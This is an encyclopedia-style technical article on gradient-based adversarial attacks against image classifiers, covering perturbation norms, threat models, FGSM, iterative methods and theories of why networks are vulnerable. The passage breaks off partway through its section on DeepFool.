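# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the large-scale evaluation of image classifiers since 2016

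## Image classifiers, small perturbations and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The usual attacks on these programs are gradient-based, which means they use the classifier's derivatives to decide how to change each pixel. Researchers have run such attacks since 2013 on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The attacks have become the standard way to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps giving right answers when someone tampers with its inputs.

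### From pixels to a loss, and back

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a gray image and three per pixel for a color one, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. For example, if a network with three classes gives "cat" a logit of 2, "dog" 1 and "ship" 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, in this case "cat".

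Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backward through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, an adjustable number inside the network. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with more images.

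The loss is also a function of the pixels, so one can hold the weights fixed and use the chain rule to carry the computation back to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this with a class score to find out which parts of a picture a network responds to. They computed the gradient of the score, its derivative with respect to each pixel, and displayed the magnitudes as a map in which bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. This took one backward pass, whereas estimating the same numbers by changing the inputs one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 color image.

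An attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find changes to an image that increase the loss. For small changes, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in that pixel. Suppose an image has four gray pixels with gradients of +3, −1, −5 and 0. Raising the first pixel by 4/255 and lowering the third by 3/255 adds about (12 + 15)/255, or 0.11, to the loss. This estimate is good only near the original image, which is one reason to keep the change small. The other reason is that a large change can alter what the image shows. If an attacker pastes a dog over a cat, the classifier is not wrong to answer "dog".

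### How large is a small change?

"Small" needs a number, and the field takes it from a family of norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a perturbation *v* with entries v₁ to vₙ:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose the four gray pixels have the values 120, 200, 40 and 90 on the usual 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker changes them to 124, 200, 37 and 90. The perturbation is (+4, 0, −3, 0).

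| Norm | What it measures | In gray levels | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries changed | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.027 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(16 + 9) = 5 | 0.020 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 | 0.016 |

The perturbation budget, written ε, is a cap on one of these norms, most often ℓ∞. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the full range. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets every value move by up to four steps, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 116 to 124. At 8/255 the range is 112 to 128. Because all the values may change at once, the number of permitted variants of a 224 × 224 color image at 4/255 has about 143,000 digits, even counting only whole steps. An undefended network can fail under much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet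 classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Three collections of labeled images recur through most of this research.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, gray, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small color photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 | 3,072 |
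| ImageNet | color photographs, often cropped to 224 × 224 pixels | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 150,528 |

Each dataset has its own customary perturbation budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These values were already common in the literature and are meant to leave every image's true label unchanged. Budgets for MNIST can be much larger. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed a quarter of the full pixel range, on the grounds that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily.

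A robustness figure means little without its norm and budget, because budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. RobustBench also has an ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could instead change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

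Researchers dispute whether the customary perturbation budgets are sensible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out nearly all the altered images. But the budgets exist mainly to test whether a classifier errs on images that any person would still label correctly, so detectability matters less to researchers than to an operator who can screen incoming images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that ℓp budgets in general match real threats poorly. They still defend the practice, probably rightly, because a model that fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, although a model that withstands them may still fail elsewhere.

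### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The main distinction in attackers' aims is between untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for each attack with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. On ImageNet they sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes to save time.

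The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these but may be able to submit inputs and read the predictions. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Computing a gradient by backpropagation requires the model's weights, so the basic gradient attack is white-box.

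Few real attackers have that much access. One argument for assuming it anyway comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. Another is that a classifier that withstands every fully informed attacker also withstands every less informed one, while the reverse does not follow. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, add that black-box attackers usually know more than the term implies. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training pictures showed animals.

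### Accuracy under attack, and why it is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says that reporting both has become standard practice, and warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configures the attack.

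Measured robustness depends on the attack used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a sample of 1,000 images for four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. One of them, ResNet-101, classified 71.0% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 46.5% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds the 4/255 budget. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, it fell to 42.2%. Both tests used the same weights, images and budget, so at least 43 of the 465 images still classified correctly under PGD had an adversarial example within the budget that PGD missed. For Swin-L, the most accurate of the four, the two attacks differed by only 1.6 points. A weaker attack can therefore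 overstate the robustness of some models more than others, which distorts comparisons between models as well as the absolute figures.

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of images that a classifier labels correctly under *all* permitted perturbations. The reported figure is less strict because it comes from an attack, which searches only some of those perturbations. A successful attack produces an image that anyone can feed to the model to confirm the error, but after a failed attack an adversarial example may still exist in a direction the search never took. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), if an attack succeeds on a fraction E of the test images, at most 1 − E of them can be robust. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. Certified methods prove for a given image that no change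 within the budget alters the answer, so they provide lower bounds, which are often well below the true value.

Computing the exact value is generally infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that for ℓp budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a directed search might find it directly.

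An evaluator can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended model so that adversarial examples are guaranteed to exist within the perturbation budget, then running the original attack on the modified model. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support any claim about the original model's robustness. Passing this test rules out some of the least meaningful results, but the measured robust accuracy is still only an upper bound on the true value.

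### The discoveries of 2013

Tampering with inputs to deceive a classifier is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Two independent studies introduced gradient-based attacks in 2013.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* as a conference paper in 2013 and posted it online in 2017. Their attack used gradient descent on the input to lower a classifier's score for the true class. To illustrate it, they took a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s and altered a "3", ten gray levels at a time, until the classifier labeled it a "7". They limited the total change (the ℓ1 distance) to 5,000 gray levels, an average of about six per pixel. Their main target was a malicious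 PDF detector that counted keywords. Because it is hard to delete parts of a PDF without breaking it, they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier.

The neural networks in the same experiment seemed much more robust because their output was nearly flat over large regions, where the gradient was close to zero and the descent stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that pulled the altered file toward typical harmless ones. This gave the search a slope to follow, and many more attacks succeeded against the same networks. Much of the networks' apparent robustness had therefore been due to the weakness of the first attack.

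Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. They had expected a network that generalizes well to new photographs to be stable in the immediate neighborhood of each one. To test this they looked for the smallest perturbation *r*, in ℓ2 length, that would make the network assign image *x* to a chosen wrong class *l* while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they minimized a substitute:

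c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalizes large changes, and the second falls as the network favors the wrong class more. The constant *c* weights the two terms against each other, and they searched for the value that gave the least distortion while still producing the error. For each value they ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients.

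The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, it altered randomly chosen pictures so that they looked unchanged but the network labeled them "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. One MNIST network with two hidden layers misclassified every training image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0–1 scale). Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. The directions that cause errors are evidently rare enough that random noise usually misses them, but a search that follows the gradient finds them reliably.

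The L-BFGS attack finds adversarial examples slowly, however, because each run needs many gradients and the search over *c* repeats the run. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) timed it on a laptop at more than 4 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. At 4 seconds each, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take over 66 hours. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen signs that training on adversarial examples could improve a network, but training needs many passes, with new examples as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues judged the procedure impractical because it took so much computation, and replaced the search with a single gradient computation per image, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

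## Theory: why one step along the sign of the gradient works

FGSM needs only one gradient because it treats the loss as linear, and for a linear function the worst perturbation within a budget has a simple formula. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss at the original image and δ the perturbation. The estimated rise in the loss is

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where *n* is the number of values in the image. The attacker wants the largest possible sum while every δᵢ stays between −ε and +ε. Each term involves only one value, so the attacker can choose them separately, adding ε where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this as

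δ = ε · sign(g)

The estimated loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In the earlier example of four gray pixels with gradients of +3, −1, −5 and 0, FGSM with ε = 4/255 changes the pixels by +4, −4, −4 and 0 gray levels and raises the estimated loss by about 0.14. The second pixel moves as far as the third, although its gradient is only a fifth as large, because the ℓ∞ constraint limits each pixel separately and moving one less would not let another move further.

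Under an ℓ2 budget, a change to one pixel leaves less for the others. The best step then points along the gradient itself:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

If this step has the same Euclidean length as the FGSM step above, 6.9 gray levels, it changes the four pixels by about +3.5, −1.2, −5.9 and 0. The estimated gain is 0.16, slightly more than with FGSM, but the change to the third pixel exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 4. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, the best step within an ℓp budget of ε raises the estimated loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under an ℓ1 budget, for example, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient.

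For logistic regression, which converts a score w·x + b into the probability of one of two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation at any ε. For a label *y* of +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The loss is not linear in the image x, but it rises whenever y(w·x + b) falls. That quantity is linear in x, so one step along the sign of the loss gradient lowers it as much as the limit ε allows.

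For a deep network, the derivation proves only that the sign step is best for the linear estimate of the loss. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), which uses FGSM in a method for making language models forget selected data, bounds the error from using this estimate. If β limits how fast the gradient can change, the true maximum loss lies within βnε²/2 of the estimated maximum. Doubling ε doubles the estimated gain but quadruples this bound.

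### Many small changes add up

Consider a linear model that gives each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 color image a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Let ε be 1/255, or one gray level. A perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

In logistic regression, lowering the score by 5.9 can cut the probability of the correct class from 95% to about 5%. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. The first shift is larger by a factor of √n, here about 388.

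This explains how a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under a much smaller adversarial change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that is at least 15 times more robust to uniform random noise than to adversarial noise. An attacker also does not need to control every direction. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), if the input has *n* dimensions, an attacker confined to a random subspace of *m* dimensions needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as long as an unconfined attacker's. With 1% of the dimensions available, that is about ten times as long, which may still be too small to notice.

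### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the formula to work on deep networks too, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Dataset and model | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
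|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the usual pixel range. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues showed one photograph that GoogLeNet misclassified after its pixel values were changed by about the size of the lowest-order bit.

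"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. Since the attack is exact for this model, 1% is its true robust accuracy at that budget, not just an upper bound.

Adding random noise to the training images gave almost no protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, with average confidences of 97.3% and 97.8%. Random noise has an expected effect of zero on any fixed weighted sum of pixels, so training rarely included the kind of change that FGSM makes. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when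 the attack targeted the whole ensemble. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove.

Goodfellow and colleagues found adversarial examples in broad regions of the space of images, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they might lie in tiny, densely scattered pockets. When Goodfellow's group varied ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST image, the logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of values.

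The RBF (radial basis function) network in the table is much less linear, since its units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored point. It made many mistakes but had very little confidence in them, whereas its average confidence on clean images was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as further support for their view that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks are too linear. The result is suggestive, but the RBF network was also a much weaker classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity.

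### Does linearity cause the vulnerability?

The derivation gives the best step for a linear loss, but it does not show that this step is large enough to change the predicted class. Whether the class changes also depends on how close the image is to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to another. A score shift of 5.9 is large if scores are usually around 3 but negligible if they are around 1,000.

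Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that adding pixels can raise the original score as fast as it raises the attacker's shift, so the ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, the attack needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both lengths are about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

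They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was entirely black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. Following its gradient from a black image turns the right half gray and then white, so by the time the classifier confidently changes its answer, a person would change theirs too. This refutes the claim that linearity and many dimensions are enough to produce adversarial examples, although natural images are far more complicated.

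Tanay and Griffin's own explanation for adversarial examples is boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a classifier's boundary tilts along a direction in which the images barely vary, it can move much closer to them while nearly all the classifier's answers stay the same. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the classifications but cuts a typical image's distance from the boundary to about a sixth. In their experiments with linear classifiers, extreme tilting was a symptom of overfitting, and a stronger penalty on large weights (regularization) reduced it.

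This explains how a classifier can be both accurate and vulnerable, and it fits the success of FGSM, since a tilted linear classifier is still linear. But it applies only when the perturbation moves an image outside the region where real images lie. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples inside that region in 2019, so such explanations cannot cover every case.

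Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend a corrected version of the dimension argument. Designers usually give units with more inputs smaller initial weights, to keep the signal about the same size from layer to layer. For a single unit with *n* inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√n, so the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows with √n instead of *n*. In the example above, weights of this size would reduce the adversarial shift from 5.9 to about 1.5. The typical random shift would fall in proportion, to 0.004, so the ratio would still be 388. They prove the same √n growth for a broad class of ReLU networks at initialization, including convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

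They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 pixels by copying neighboring pixels, and trained networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew with √n and the networks became more vulnerable. Strong adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and eventually removed it. This effect of training probably reconciles the result with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits, because their regularized linear classifier had learned nearly the same smooth pattern at both sizes.

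### How linear is a network near an image?

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes a different linear function in each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every region a straight line passes through. They found many regions between test images and their FGSM versions, at a higher density than along random directions (by a median factor of 1.36 in one group of normally trained networks). When they used the gradient at the starting image to estimate the gradients farther along the line, the average error exceeded 250%. They concluded that the basic assumption behind the linear explanation was false.

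Their result rules out the strict version of that assumption, but FGSM can work without it. The attack needs thousands of small changes to keep raising the loss in total, and they can do so even while the gradient changes considerably. Suppose a random error 2.5 times as long as the gradient is added to the gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. If the original gradient's 3,072 entries are roughly normally distributed, the error typically changes the estimated increase in loss by only about 6%, because its contributions across the entries mostly cancel.

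Real errors are not necessarily random, however. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, reports that accuracy under FGSM sometimes rises again as ε grows, even at small ε, where it changes smoothly. A longer step can therefore do less damage than a shorter one. This could not happen if the loss were linear along the step, and it is one reason to use several smaller steps.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear regions along lines in networks trained for robustness. These networks were more linear near the test images, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. The steepness of the loss seems to matter more. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and found that vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, regardless of method. They measured vulnerability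 with iterative attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 gray levels, whereas the customary limit is 8. Their evidence therefore supports the linear account best for very small perturbations.

Mathematicians have proved that one gradient step is enough to find adversarial examples for some networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for networks whose width is not exponentially large in the number of inputs, and described the result as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a suitable step reverses a two-layer network's answer, and that the step's length relative to the input shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows. *Existence of Adversarial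 Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that such examples also exist for convolutional networks, but does not give a way to find them.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied one. Their network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output, and the simplest version of their proof combines three facts that hold with high probability:

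- The output at the original input is at most *a* in size.
- The gradient there has length at least *C*.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Throughout that neighborhood the gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than *a*, so the output changes sign. A longer argument shows that a single step also works, with probability at least 0.95. The length of the step, relative to that of a typical input, is of order 1/√n, and this is essentially the smallest order possible. For an input of 150,528 values, 1/√n is about 0.26%, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor that multiplies it.

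These proofs use the ℓ2 gradient step, not the sign step, and they describe untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem also requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ordinary ReLU. Training can considerably change how vulnerable a network is. Bubeck and colleagues note, for example, that adversarial training produces networks with some resistance to one-step attacks.

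### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the vulnerable directions to the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst permitted perturbation. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including faint patterns that people cannot see and an attacker can easily reverse.

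To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with random labels. A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, each new label followed from the old one by a fixed rule, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently misclassify the test images. The new network still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that applies to real photographs.

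This is compatible with the linear account. Predictive but fragile patterns can explain why the gradient points where it does, and the way many small changes add up explains why a tiny perturbation can reverse them. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analyze linear classifiers on artificial data whose features differ in usefulness and robustness. They find that protecting some directions lowers clean accuracy while protecting others does not, so even a linear model can sometimes be made less vulnerable without losing accuracy.

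Researchers dispute how far the feature account extends. In *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), Lai, Dong and Jin recount Wallace's objection that the new network might have inherited its ability from the first network's labeling errors. Ilyas and colleagues replied that only non-robust features could have carried the information across. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. They worked in ordinary supervised training but did poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and in transfer to other tasks.

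Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. The relabeling experiment shows that useful patterns cause some adversarial examples, but not what share.

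Newer theories concern how networks represent what they have learned. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that the set of images a network assigns to one concept has far too many dimensions, and that robustness requires reducing them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability in full-size networks remains indirect.

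## White-box experiments: from one step to iterative attacks

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, and that gradient becomes less reliable the farther the attack moves. An attacker with access to the model can instead take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, July 2016) introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM). The paper first compared the attacks digitally on ImageNet, then used photographs of printed adversarial images for its main experiment.

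### The basic iterative method on ImageNet

BIM starts from the original image X and repeats one update:

X₀ = X,  Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ + α · sign(g(Xₙ)))

Here g(Xₙ) is the gradient of the loss at the current image and α is the step size. The clipping function keeps each value within the budget and within the range of valid pixels. If *x* is a pixel's original value and *v* is the value after the step,

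Clip(v) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, v))

With ε = 8, for example, a pixel that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, because pixel values cannot exceed 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one gray level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. A pixel needs ε steps to reach the edge of its permitted range, so this rule leaves a few steps for changes of direction.

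They also proposed a targeted version for ImageNet. Many of its 1,000 classes are nearly alike, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The iterative least-likely-class method aims for a worse error, such as labeling a dog an airplane. It picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, then lowers the loss for that class:

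Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ − α · sign(g*(Xₙ)))

where g* is the gradient of the loss computed as if the least likely class were the correct one.

Kurakin and colleagues ran all three attacks against the Inception v3 network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128 gray levels. FGSM halved the accuracy even at ε = 2, but raising ε further made little difference until ε = 32. Accuracy then fell slowly and came close to zero at ε = 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognizable even to people. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM at ε below 48, but stopped improving beyond that.

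Exact accuracies for Inception v3 networks with ordinary training come from a second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*:

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
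| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a network with less training, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. Still, at ε = 4, a single step toward the least likely class lowered accuracy about as much as BIM's five steps, so the choice of loss evidently matters as well as the number of steps.

The last two rows also show that an iterative attack can be far from the worst case. At ε = 16, BIM left 25.9% of the images correctly classified, while the least-likely-class attack left 0.7%. BIM therefore missed an adversarial example within the budget for at least 12,600 of the 50,000 images.

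When BIM did cause an error, it was more likely than a single step to push the correct class out of the network's top five guesses. At ε = 16, this happened in about 96% of the errors under BIM, compared with about 61% of those under the single step toward the least likely class.

### How a longer step can do less damage

FGSM levels off because its direction is fixed. As ε grows, the image moves farther along a line that was the best choice only at the start. A made-up classifier with two pixels shows how this can fail. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the pixels in gray levels, and let the margin *m* be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one:

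m = 7 − 3a − 5b + 2b²

The classifier errs when *m* is below zero. The boundary, where *m* = 0, is a parabola because of the b² term.

At the original image, raising either pixel lowers the margin, so FGSM with ε = 3 adds 3 to both. The linear estimate ignores the b² term and predicts a margin of 7 − 9 − 15 = −17. The true margin is +1, and the classifier still gives the right answer. BIM, with three steps of one gray level, does better:

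| Image | a | b | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 7 | right |
| BIM, step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |
| BIM, step 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | wrong |
| BIM, step 3 | 3 | 1 | −5 | wrong |
| FGSM, ε = 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | right |

Both attacks start in the same direction. After two steps, according to the new gradient, raising the second pixel further would increase the margin, so BIM lowers that pixel. FGSM continues in the original direction and passes through the region where the classifier is wrong into one where it is right again. FGSM would have succeeded with ε = 2.

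The final BIM image changes the second pixel by only one of the three gray levels allowed. Kurakin and colleagues also found on ImageNet that iterative attacks did not always end at the edge of the permitted range, and that their perturbations looked finer than FGSM's.

Results from Carlini and Wagner suggest that overshooting is common on real networks too. They searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM worked on each image, instead of fixing ε in advance. Untargeted FGSM then succeeded on every one of 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, with an average ε of 0.004 on the 0–1 scale, or about one gray level. In the table of ImageNet accuracies above, a fixed ε of two gray levels left more than half of the correct answers intact. The tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the gap would be hard to explain if a longer step always did more damage.

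### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

A minimum-norm attack replaces the question of whether a given budget is enough with the question of how small a change would be enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool, an untargeted attack of this kind, on the geometry of linear classifiers. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest change in ℓ2 length that reaches the boundary is

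r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. If f(x) = 10 and w = (3, 4), for instance, the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away and the change is (−1.2, −1.6).

With more than two classes, DeepFool treats each logit as linear near the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary between the predicted class and each other class. That distance is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest boundary. A class whose logit is 2 below the predicted class's, with a gradient difference of length 1, has a boundary at distance 2, while a class whose logit is 6 below, with a gradient difference of length 6, has one at distance 1.

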